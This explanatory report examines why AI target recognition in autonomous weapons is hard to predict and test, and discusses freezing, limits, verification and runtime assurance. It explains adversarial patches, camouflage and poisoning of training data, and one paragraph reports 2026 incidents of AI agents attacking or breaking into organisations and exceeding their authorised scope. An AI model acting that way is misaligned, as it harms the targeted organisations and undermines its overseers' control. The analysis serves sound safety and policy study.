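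A classifier can give unfamiliar objects higher confidence scores than familiar ones, the opposite of what designers might hope. Awais and colleagues tested this by leaving one of three ship types out of the training data and then showing the classifier all three. They calculated how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar ship would get a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 50% is no better than chance. In the sharper of their two collections, the best of six models reached only 42.5% when the unfamiliar ships were tankers and 42.1% when they were fishing boats, so the unfamiliar ship got the higher score more than half the time.

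Other cases were better, such as 62.9% for cargo ships in the same collection and 75.0% for fishing boats in the other. But a weapon's designer can't know which case will apply, because nobody has listed the unfamiliar objects the weapon will encounter. Raising the threshold doesn't help when unfamiliar objects score higher than real targets, because the weapon would start rejecting tanks before it rejected tractors.

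Gaps in the training data can make learned behaviour even harder to predict. A vehicle's radar image changes with how steeply the radar points down at it. Shaya tested networks at angles missing from their training data. On average, they were right 57% of the time when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Shaya then gave a network images of 30 vehicle types at both a shallow and a steep angle, 45 degrees apart, but images of ten other types at the shallow angle only. At the steep angle it recognised those ten types just 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when *none* of the 40 types had steep images in training. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 well-covered types, where random guessing would have produced 75%. Shaya's explanation is that the network learned to treat the look of a steep image as a sign that it showed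 one of those 30. (Shaya calls these errors confident, but the paper gives no confidence scores.)

If image recognition on drones has the same problem, an army could do harm by collecting good data only on its targets. Suppose it has filmed enemy tanks from every angle but has almost no pictures of ambulances from directly above. Adding the tank footage to the training data might make its drones more likely to mistake an ambulance for a tank during a steep dive.

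### Nets, decoys and printed patterns

People can deliberately cause a distribution shift to stop a weapon from recognising them. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. Its mean average precision was 86.6 on other photographs without camouflage, but 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles with real camouflage. Branches and foliage reduced it to 54.1 and nets to 60.4, because they break up a vehicle's outline. The score was 75.4 with multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor and leaves more of its shape intact.

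These were mostly close-up pictures taken from the ground, and the vehicles were easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. The camouflaged vehicles included the Russian T-90 and the American M1A2, and a weapon that confuses the two may attack its own side. A drone looking for small, distant vehicles from the air could have more trouble finding them at all, though this experiment didn't measure that.

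Infrared cameras see through some visual camouflage, but *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that special coatings and heat management can make a vehicle stand out less from its surroundings or break up its heat pattern.

Conversely, a decoy can make a network detect a target that is not there. An inflatable tank only has to reproduce the features the network uses, which may be fewer than a person would check. A soldier might notice that the tank has left no tracks in the snow, but a network that responds mainly to a turret and a warm engine would not. Striking a decoy may only waste an expensive drone, but if the decoy is beside an occupied house, the strike can also kill people.

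An enemy could also alter a vehicle's appearance with a pattern that means nothing to a person but lowers a network's scores. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed such patterns and tested them outdoors against a network that detects cars from above. A pattern on the roof reduced the network's score for the presence of a car to between about a fifth and a third of its normal value. In computer simulations, patterns on the ground around the car had worked best, but the roof pattern was more effective on real cars, so even the people designing the attack could not rely on simulation to predict which placement would work best.

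Woo and Lee used an old detector and assumed that the attacker knew everything about it, which an enemy seldom would. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that many attacks from the academic literature may fail in real situations, and that hacking the computers would often be more practical for someone with access to them. RAND, the American research organisation, also points to more practical and more effective methods than specially computed patterns. An army that wants to hide its tanks will probably start with branches and nets, which lowered the score by about 30 points in the TNO experiment.

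### Why war is a hard case

Makers of self-driving cars also have to cope with snow and unusual vehicles, but soldiers, unlike cyclists, change their appearance to hide from the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone recognises 95% of uncovered tanks and 40% of tanks under nets, and that one tank in ten has a net during the trials. The testers will correctly report that the drone recognises about 90% of tanks. If the enemy then puts nets over nine tanks in ten, the figure falls to about 46%, although the drone hasn't changed. The trial result depended partly on how many tanks had nets, which the enemy could change within days.

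War also makes it hard to collect the data that would reveal such weaknesses. In *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) concludes that autonomous systems can't always be expected to perform in the field as they did in testing. He calls their failures "known unknowns" because they are inevitable yet impossible to anticipate. In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, he says that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems fail in unusually "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" ways.

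Anyone could have foreseen that nets would make tanks harder to recognise, and a careful developer can list many such dangers to help decide where to test. But the list doesn't give commanders an error rate, because it is much harder to foresee which combination of ground, angle, weather and damage will push a particular model over its threshold, or how often that will happen.

Training data is scarcest for people whom the law protects. Suppose developers have 100,000 labelled images of enemy soldiers, and only 20 of them show someone surrendering. A model that labels all 20 as ordinary fighters loses only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. Training reduces the average penalty over all the images, so these 20 have little influence on the model's parameters unless the developers give them extra weight.

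Even with extra weight, 20 examples can't cover the ways in which people surrender. They may raise their hands, wave a cloth, or lie still because they are wounded, and a wounded person may look much like a sniper lying in wait. Actors can stage some of these scenes, but nobody knows how closely a staged surrender resembles a real one through a thermal camera at night. Records of real attacks don't solve the problem either, because an exploding drone's own footage stops when it hits someone, and often no one can establish afterwards whether that person was trying to surrender.

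Good images are scarce even for vehicles. Stein and colleagues could find pictures of camouflaged vehicles for only seven of their 15 types, and of multi-spectral camouflage for only four. Armies may hold private footage that would fill some of these gaps.

### Weapons that keep learning

An adaptive weapon could learn about the enemy's new nets within days or even during a flight. That is the best reason to build one, but learning after deployment creates its own hazards.

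Learning a new skill can destroy an old one, because both depend on the same parameters. A very simple heat-seeking model might have one parameter, the number of degrees by which a vehicle must be warmer than the ground before the model treats it as a running tank. After a winter of training, this is 10. In summer, parked civilian cars become 20 degrees warmer than the ground, so further training raises the parameter to 25 to exclude them. On the first cold night of autumn, the model misses a tank that is 15 degrees warmer than the ground. A real network has millions of parameters and can learn to handle both seasons, but training it only on summer data does nothing to ensure that it keeps what it learned in winter.

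Developers who retrain a model at a base can often avoid this by mixing old images with new ones. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from two new collections to their original training images, the detector's score on the original collections rose from 63.3 to 63.8. A drone that learns in flight may have no room to store old images and no time to retrain on them.

Even careful retraining can improve performance in some conditions and worsen it in others. Stein's team added computer-generated pictures of camouflaged vehicles to its training data. When it raised their share from a quarter to a half, the score for multi-spectral camouflage rose from 76.5 to 79.8, but the score for foliage fell from 68.9 to 62.9. The results varied considerably between runs, so the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable, but their direction is plausible. A commander who heard only about the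 improvement would struggle to predict what the drone would do in a wood.

Other weapons might learn by trial and error from a reward, a number that the designers attach to each outcome. Suppose a drone receives 1 point for hitting a tank and loses 9 for hitting anything else. If *p* is the chance that the object is a tank, attacking increases the expected reward when

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.9.

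This rule is cautious only if someone discovers and records the drone's mistakes. If one mistaken attack in ten comes to light and the others count as zero, the average penalty is 0.9 points instead of 9, and attacking raises the drone's average score whenever *p* is above 0.47. The drone would then learn to attack some objects that are more likely than not to be something else, which the rule was meant to prevent.

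In 2026, general-purpose AI models, which can plan and carry out long tasks, sometimes behaved in ways their developers had not expected. According to OpenAI's incident report, a group of its agents probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These reports matter for any weapon that such a model runs, but they provide very little evidence about a small network that only looks for vehicles in a camera image.

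An enemy can also influence what an adaptive weapon learns. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes training images of military vehicles with small changes to the background that depended on the type of vehicle. The researchers chose one of the changes to blend with its surroundings, which makes it hard for a person to spot. To tamper with a frozen model in this way, an enemy would need access to the training data before the model was finished. But an adaptive weapon collects its data on the battlefield, where the enemy controls much of what there is to film. If the enemy shows the weapon enough worthless decoys, for example, the model may learn to ignore the real tanks they resemble.

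Two adaptive weapons that leave the factory with identical parameters will also come to behave differently if each learns from its own flights. After a month, a drone that has flown over snowy forest and one that has flown over a town may give different scores to the same picture. Chance alone can produce large differences. In one of the TNO experiments with camouflage, three training runs used the same images and settings and differed only in the random numbers the software drew. Their scores had a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

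Testing one drone would then reveal less and less about the others. One advantage is that drones with different parameters are less likely than copies of a frozen model to make the same mistake on the same day. But an army that wanted to know how its fleet would behave might have to keep testing every drone.

### When many systems interact

Autonomous weapons also respond to each other, and testing one weapon alone can't show how they will interact. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call a system unstable if a small change in its input can produce a large change in its output. Every weapon with a threshold is unstable at that threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, for example, the weapon flies on at a score of 0.849 and attacks at 0.851. They point out that when one unstable system feeds another,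 the instability may grow along the chain. People are part of these chains too, and an operator under pressure may have a different aim from the machine's. Their argument is conceptual and uses an imaginary air traffic control system as its example, so it doesn't show how often such failures would happen.

Two drones that share data can attack a target that neither would attack alone. Suppose each gives the same tractor a tank score of 0.80, below their attack threshold of 0.85, and their software combines the scores as independent evidence. If a tank and a harmless vehicle were equally likely beforehand, each score gives odds of 4 to 1, and together they give 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, so both drones attack. But the drones run the same model and view the same muddy scene, so the second score adds almost no information. The correct probability is still close to 0.80, even if the individual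 scores were accurate.

Weapons can also be hard to predict when they interact, even if each follows a simple, readable rule. Suppose one army's drones attack any aircraft that flies straight towards them, and another army's drones fly straight towards any nearby aircraft to inspect it. Each fleet may patrol harmlessly for months, but when they meet, the second army's drones approach the first's, which attack, starting a battle that no commander ordered. Each army could have tested its own drones thoroughly without discovering this, because neither had the other's software to test against. Even within one fleet, 100 drones form 4,950 pairs, and if the drones are adaptive, the way any pair interacts may change from week to week.

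## How far an adaptive weapon can be made predictable

The simplest way to stop a fleet of drones from changing week by week is to turn off their learning. Armies can also restrict where and how often a drone attacks, prevent it from attacking unfamiliar objects, prove some properties of its network mathematically, or let a simpler program override the network. All of these make a weapon more predictable in some respect, but only the limits on where and how often it attacks and the override still work when the network does something nobody foresaw.

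### Freezing the model and reviewing changes

Developers can turn an adaptive weapon into a series of frozen ones. When they freeze a model, they can compute a fingerprint of the file, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one parameter does. Each drone checks the fingerprint before take-off, so crews know they are flying the version testers examined. When footage from the front reveals a problem, the developers train a new version at a base. Testers repeat the old trials and add new ones, and lawyers review the new version if the change is significant, as called for in the UN draft. Crews load it only after these steps.

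Someone also has to decide which changes are significant. It makes more sense to compare the old and new versions' decisions than to measure how much the parameters changed, because a tiny change in parameters can push many borderline objects over the attack threshold. An army could run both versions on 10,000 reference images and order a full review if more than 20 decisions differ, or if the new version would attack even one civilian vehicle that the old one would have left alone. A set with enough camouflaged vehicles would probably have caught the trade-off in the TNO experiment, where extra training images helped with one type of camouflage and hurt with another. The comparison would not reveal changes in how the model treats things that appear in none of the images.

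All this testing and review takes time. In the earlier example, a drone recognised about 90% of tanks until the enemy put nets over most of them, and about 46% afterwards. Suppose three days of retraining can bring the figure back up to 85%, but testing and review take another 30 days. If the drones come across 20 tanks a day, they will miss about 230 tanks during those 30 days that the retrained version would have recognised. By then the enemy may have switched to a different disguise, in which case the new version will have passed its tests against tactics that are no longer in use.

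Delaying updates can also endanger civilians. Suppose farmers start hiding their tractors from drones under nets, and the old model classifies the netted tractors as tanks. A ban on quick updates would keep the faulty model in service for a month, but the commander could ground the drones or shrink their search area the same day, since neither step changes the model. Freezing the model therefore protects civilians best when an army is willing to stop using the weapon during repairs, and an army that is losing ground may be unwilling to do so.

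### Limits on attacks, time and area

Operating limits don't require anyone to understand the model. Suppose each attack has a 2% chance of being mistaken, and the drone may attack no more than four times before it has to return or disarm itself. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078, or about 7.8%.

With 20 attacks, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 33%. Limiting the attacks per mission doesn't improve the recogniser, so each attack still has a 2% chance of being mistaken. If 500 drones make four attacks each, the army should still expect about 40 mistaken attacks. To control that total, it would need to limit the number of missions as well.

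If the errors are correlated, the average is still 0.08 mistaken attacks per mission, but in the extreme case all four attacks are mistaken in 2% of missions and none in the rest.

A time limit makes it less likely that the commander's information will become outdated during the search. Suppose reconnaissance shows no civilians in a valley at noon, and civilian vehicles then drive in at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that at least one will arrive is 15% during a 20-minute search and 95% during a six-hour search. An area limit reduces the number of people within the weapon's reach and the amount of ground the commander's staff have to check.

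Hand-written code that an engineer can read is enough to enforce these limits, using a counter, a clock and a navigation system. A limit on target types is much weaker, because the drone relies on its network to identify objects. If the network classifies a tractor as a tank, the drone will break a "tanks only" rule without triggering any alarm.

Jamming can also weaken the area limit. A drone that loses satellite navigation may have to estimate its position from its own movements. If the error is 2% of the distance flown, the drone could be 400 metres off after 20 kilometres, so planners would have to keep the boundary at least that far from the nearest village.

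### Holding back from unfamiliar objects

Engineers can also program a weapon to abstain, which means making no decision about an object that looks too unlike the training images. This difference is hard to measure, but the network's raw values provide one clue. In the earlier tractor example, raw values of 5, 2 and 1 gave the same tank score as −5, −8 and −9. If nearly all real tanks in trials had produced a highest raw value above 3, the software could block an attack on an object whose highest value was −5, whatever its tank score.

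Another method uses the list of numbers that the network computes for each object just before it computes the raw values. Tanks tend to produce similar lists, so the software can measure how far a new object's list is from those of the training images and abstain if the distance is too great.

Suppose a drone's software would otherwise attack 950 tanks and 50 tractors, and its check flags 10% of the tanks and 80% of the tractors as unfamiliar. The drone then attacks 855 tanks and 10 tractors. The share of mistaken attacks falls from 5% to 1.2%, but the drone no longer attacks 95 of the tanks.

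The 80% is the least trustworthy number here because testers can measure it only on objects they thought to include, and an unfamiliar object may produce numbers that look ordinary. Larwood and colleagues suggest that a system could notify people when it reaches the edge of the conditions it was designed for, but they concede that this edge could be difficult to detect. They call validating such boundaries an open research question.

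Nor does the check help when something looks familiar but isn't a lawful target, like the wounded soldier who resembles a sniper.

When a drone abstains, it can send the image to a person if the radio link works. If the link is jammed, it can only fly on, return or destroy itself. If a warship's gun holds fire because an incoming missile looks odd, the missile may destroy the ship. Enemies can also exploit the rule by making their tanks look strange. The drones would then at least err towards sparing civilians, but their owners might respond by switching the check off.

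### A cut-off with a statistical promise

The abstention thresholds above were guesses. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a mathematical guarantee about how often the system will be wrong.

Suppose developers set aside 1,000 labelled images that they didn't use for training, known as calibration cases. For each one they compute a misfit, which is 1 minus the score that the correct class received. They want the correct class to be ruled out in no more than 1% of new cases, so they sort the misfits from smallest to largest and take the one in position

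(1,000 + 1) × 0.99 = 990.99, rounded up to 991.

If the 991st smallest misfit is 0.95, the drone lists, for every new object, all the classes with a misfit of 0.95 or less, meaning a score of at least 0.05. An object with scores of 0.80 for tank, 0.18 for truck and 0.02 for background gets the list "tank, truck", so a drone programmed to attack only when "tank" is the sole class listed flies on. An object that scores 0.97 for tank and less than 0.05 for everything else gets the list "tank", and the drone may attack.

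The promise holds because, if the new object comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 991 is therefore 991 ÷ 1,001, or just over 99%. This doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is, but a poor network produces longer lists, so the drone abstains more often.

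However, the 99% is an average over possible sets of calibration cases and over all objects, including those the drone would never attack. With 1,000 calibration cases, the true error rate for a particular set will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. Suppose a drone flies over 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks. A 1% error rate means about 100 wrong lists. If all of those are for civilian trucks and contain only "tank", the drone attacks 100 trucks and at most 100 tanks, so at least half of its attacks are mistaken even though 99% of its lists are correct.

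Developers can do better by calibrating on civilian vehicles separately, but a 1% error target could still mean 99 mistaken attacks on the 9,900 civilian vehicles. Reducing that to about one would require a target of 1 in 10,000, which takes at least 9,999 calibration images of civilian vehicles. The developers in the earlier example had only 20 images of people surrendering, so their strictest useful target for that group is 1 in 21, which would require using all 20 images for calibration.

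The guarantee also holds only if the objects the weapon encounters resemble the calibration cases. If developers calibrate in summer and the drone flies in snow, or if the enemy puts up nets, the error rate is no longer guaranteed. Every new version of the model also needs a new cut-off. Computing one takes little time, so conformal prediction could suit a weapon with weekly updates, as long as someone can supply fresh images with reliable labels. Some variants tolerate changing conditions by adjusting the cut-off after each error, but they work only if someone discovers the errors, which is often impossible after a strike.

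### What mathematicians can prove about a network

Formal verification can provide certainty, while the methods above offer only probabilities. A program takes a network and a precisely stated property, then proves that the property holds for every input in some range, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

In a very small network, the raw value for "tank" minus the raw value for "truck" might be 2*a* − 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3 in one picture, the difference is 0.3 and the network outputs "tank". If each pixel may change by up to 0.02, the lowest possible difference is 2 × 0.58 − 3 × 0.32 = 0.20. This is above zero, which proves that the network outputs "tank" for all of the infinitely many pictures in this range. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the lowest difference is −0.2, so the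 proof fails.

Real networks are much harder to check, mainly because many of their units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. When the program can't determine whether a unit's input will be negative or positive, it has to consider both cases. Fifty such units could produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a thousand trillion, although good programs can rule out most of them in large groups.

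Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's rules. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for a set of related problems may total at most six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, since a false proof of safety would be worse than none. The problem sets included VGG-16, an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters, so a network's size alone no longer rules out using these tools on it. But a tool may run out of time on a large network, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

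They also note that computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary between two classes can depend on the software that runs the network. A proof about the network on a laboratory computer may therefore not quite hold when the network runs on a drone's chip.

As in the two-pixel example, the programs usually prove that no small change to a particular picture will alter the label an image classifier gives it. This is useful against an enemy who wants to fool the network with faint patterns. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) point out in *Generate and Verify* that such a proof does not show which images in general the network will classify correctly. A network that mislabels a tractor as a tank may keep doing so after every small change to the picture.

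Commanders would much rather have a proof that the weapon never attacks a civilian, but stating that property formally would require a mathematical definition of which pixel patterns show a civilian. Serrano and colleagues consider such a definition impossible even for "pedestrian". Defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head doesn't help, because those concepts are just as hard to specify, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes. According to *CAMUS* (2019), anyone who could extract the number and location of pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve.

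"Civilian" is even harder to define in terms of pixels, because it is a legal status. A farmer and a fighter out of uniform may produce identical images, and no definition based on pixels could then separate them.

Researchers can partly get around this by generating the images themselves. Serrano and colleagues worked with a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They trained a second network to generate the view from any given distance and angle, divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells, and had a program try to prove for each cell that the estimate would be within 0.25 metres of the truth. The result covers infinitely many images, but only those the second network can generate. An equivalent proof for a weapon would cover only simulated civilians. The images in the study were also small, at 16 by 16 pixels in greyscale, so each contained 256 numbers,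 compared with about 920,000 from the imaginary drone's camera.

### A simple controller that overrides the learned one

In runtime assurance, engineers who can't prove that a learned controller is safe add a simple program that they can check. This program monitors the controller and takes over when the system gets close to a limit.

The best-known example is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, learned agents piloted it in 12 flight tests against simulated opponents in December 2022. In 2023 they flew it against a real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first in-air dogfights between an F-16 under AI control and one with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

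The learned agents' control of the aircraft was always limited. The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the outlet that the agents were "completely unproven robots", but every test was considered no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

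This arrangement also let engineers change the agents quickly. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* says engineers retrained the AI daily and flew the new version the next morning. An official quoted by AFRL said a team could update its agents and fly them again within hours without raising airworthiness issues. So developers can avoid the slow response that comes with freezing and re-review if the safety case depends entirely on a part that stays the same, because they can then change the rest as often as they like.

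Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, adds that safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the report comes from the Air Force's own press office and omits how often the automatic trips activated.

A newer approach takes control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report on a system that mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn:

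command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The program repeatedly simulates the turn from the aircraft's current position and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then sets λ = e^(−β × margin), where the engineers choose β. If β is 0.5 and the margin is in seconds, λ is below 0.01 at ten seconds, so the pilot hardly notices the system. λ rises to 0.37 at two seconds and 1 at zero.

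In September 2024 a human pilot on the X-62A deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and location. The aircraft stayed within its altitude band and permitted airspace, and the team counts all 14 test points as successes. But the acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g*, because the real aircraft responds in more complicated ways than the simplified model in the safety software. The mathematical guarantee holds for the model, so engineers have to add a margin for the difference between the model and the aircraft. Singletary heads a company that develops such software, so independent tests are desirable.

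A human pilot flew those flights, but an earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), had applied a similar filter to a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A. In February The Aviationist (2026) reported tests of AI missile-evasion software on the aircraft, again with pilots aboard who could disengage it.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in Air Force tests in April 2026, an AI agent intercepted a T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights using live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful. Neither account gives the number of attempts.

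Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that tested rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. An autonomous weapon would need similar rules, but the announcement gives no results.

Test flights are also much more orderly than war. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly as a wingman. The test was to take place in daylight, with scenarios set in advance, a safety pilot and no adversary. A small attack drone has no safety pilot, but in most situations it has the simple backup of not attacking, which remains available until shortly before impact.

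The more serious limitation is that the simple program can check only quantities that ordinary instruments measure, such as altitude, acceleration and distance from a boundary. It can't check whether a target is lawful. If engineers had a simple, verified program that could recognise lawful targets, they would install it in place of the network. Runtime assurance can therefore make a drone respect its area, time limit and number of attacks, but it can't stop the drone from hitting a tractor within those limits.

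*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables along the seabed. Its engineers combined several of these methods, verifying aspects of the networks that interpret its sonar and monitoring the vehicle during missions. However, Farrell and colleagues conclude that the problem of assuring autonomous systems in general remains unresolved.

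### Whether a bounded weapon is predictable enough

Advocates can make a better case for a weapon with enforced limits than for an unrestricted one. As in the desert example, commanders may be able to foresee the effects of an attack without knowing which target the drone will choose. If a drone can attack at most four times, within two square kilometres and 20 minutes, its commander knows the worst that can happen, and that may be enough to decide whether to use it.

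This argument works in a stretch of sea where only enemy warships are in range. It would even apply to a drone that learned in flight, as long as the learning couldn't alter the code that enforces the limits.

Near a village, the worst outcome might be that the weapon hits four full buses and kills 160 civilians. No commander could accept that to destroy a few military trucks, so they would have to argue that it is extremely unlikely. That argument depends on the error rate, which can't be worked out from the limits on the weapon. If the weapon is adaptive, its error rate may also have changed since it was last measured.

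Even if a drone has a low error rate, the commander doesn't know which object it will hit, and this makes precautions harder. A commander who has picked out one truck can check who is near it and wait until they leave, but one who has approved four attacks somewhere in a valley has to keep checking the whole valley until the drone has finished.

Tighter limits reduce that work. If a military truck is the only vehicle in a 200-metre square and the drone has two minutes to find it, the officer has practically chosen the target. But armies want drones that can search, largely because they don't know where the targets are, so the pressure to widen the limits will be constant. Once the limits are wide enough to include civilians, whether the weapon is predictable enough depends mostly on how well its users know its error rate.

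## How much testing shows that a weapon is reliable

The obvious way to estimate a weapon's error rate is to test it many times and count the errors. Even if there are no errors, some doubt remains, because an unreliable weapon can pass many tests by luck. Statisticians can calculate how many tests in a row the weapon must pass before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

The amount of testing needed depends on what the testers are measuring. Reliability, as defined earlier, depends on the stated conditions and on the period or number of uses. A drone that attacks the right object 99 times in 100 on open ground in daylight may do so only 90 times in 100 in a town at dusk, so "99% reliable" means little without the conditions.

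The required error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per mission or per vehicle. Suppose a drone passes 1,000 civilian vehicles on each mission, and its army wants fewer than one mistaken attack per 100 missions. That means fewer than one mistaken attack per 100,000 civilian vehicles passed. Testers who want to check this vehicle by vehicle have to show the drone a very large number of vehicles.

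In the calculations below, an error is a mistaken attack. Other failures, such as a flat battery, also make a weapon less reliable, but they seldom kill bystanders.

### Trials without an error

If a drone makes an error with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a drone would get through 100 trials without an error 37% of the time, so a flawless hundred is weak evidence that the rate is lower. Testers commonly want that chance to be 5% or less. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for *n* gives

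n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Error rate to rule out | Flawless trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 4 years |

The number of test encounters needed is roughly 3 divided by the allowed error rate. For the drone that may wrongly attack only one civilian vehicle in 100,000, that is about 300,000 encounters.

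If a drone completes 299 trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. This means that a drone with an error rate of 1% or more would complete 299 trials without an error at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the drone's error rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe about the drone before the trials.

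Good weapons often fail this test. A drone with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. Testers can plan a longer series that allows for some errors, since one error in 473 trials or two in 628 also supports the claim that the rate is below 1%. But they have to choose the plan beforehand. If a manufacturer runs three series of 299 trials and reports only the best one, a drone with a 1% error rate has a 14% chance of being reported as error-free.

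The trials must also be independent. A crew learns little from its thirtieth attack on the same truck on the same sunny day. Suppose testers run 30 trials a day for ten days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same. A standard correction divides the 300 trials by 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so they are equivalent to about 44 independent trials. Even if all 300 succeed, testers can rule out only error rates above about 6.6%.

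### Different conditions and new versions

Trials on a desert range measure a drone's error rate on that range. If an army wants a rate below 1% in each of ten environments, and has no reason to expect the drone to perform similarly across them, testers need 299 flawless trials in each environment, or 2,990 altogether. If they instead spread about 300 trials over all ten, 30 flawless trials in snow rule out only error rates above 9.5% there. The pooled result does limit the average error rate across the ten environments, but the rate in snow could be higher than that average, which matters to an army that fights there all winter.

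Even a drone with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would have only about a 5% chance of completing all 2,990 trials across the ten series without an error. A realistic plan therefore allows for some errors in each environment, which requires even more trials.

Testing under more conditions also requires more trials. Four seasons, three kinds of terrain, day or night, and vehicles with or without nets make 48 combinations, which would take 14,352 flawless trials at 299 per combination. Engineers can reduce the number if they can show that some differences don't matter. That is harder for a trained network than for a hand-written rule, because distribution shift can affect the network in unexpected ways.

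After a model update, the 299 trials of the old parameters provide no evidence about the new ones unless there is some link between the two versions. An army that updated its drones every week and repeated the series each time would need 15,548 trials a year for a single environment.

The comparison of old and new decisions described earlier can sometimes supply the link, if engineers replay recordings from the drone's sensors through both versions. When the two decide differently in some share of cases, the new version's error rate can't exceed the old one's by more than that share:

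new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases decided differently

Suppose both versions make the same decision on 29,956 representative recordings. That puts the share of cases where they differ below 0.01%, so if 299 real trials put the old version's error rate below 1%, the new version's is below 1.01%. Each separate result has 95% confidence, but the combined result has at least 90%, because either one could be due to chance. Nobody needs to know what the recordings show, since the check only compares decisions.

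However, this works best for updates that change almost nothing, and developers who retrain a model to recognise tanks under a new kind of net want its decisions to change. Replays also can't show what the drone would have seen if the new version had made it turn left.

Testers of a weapon that learns in flight would have to test the whole learning process. If armies intend to let each drone learn for a month, each trial has to include a month of learning followed by an attack. Supporting an error rate below 1% would take 299 such trials, each on a separate drone, and the result would apply only to drones that learn under similar conditions.

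### Comparing a drone with people

Showing that a drone is better than a person takes far more trials than showing that it is fairly good, because both error rates are uncertain. Suppose the drone's true rate is 1% and the human baseline is 2%. The standard formula for the number of trials on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of finding a difference this large when it exists, so testers would miss it one time in five. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02, the formula gives about 2,300 trials each for the drone and the people. Testers would expect about 23 errors from the drone and 46 from the people.

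Small differences are much harder to detect. Telling a 1% error rate from a 1.1% error rate takes about 163,000 trials in each group, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

Showing the same scenes to the drone and to people makes their error rates easier to compare. If half of the drone's errors occur in scenes that people also get wrong, about 1,600 shared scenes are enough to compare error rates of 1% and 2%. But people behave differently when they know that nobody will shoot at them, so thousands of trials in a quiet room may give a precise estimate that differs from their error rate in combat.

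### Requirements too strict to test

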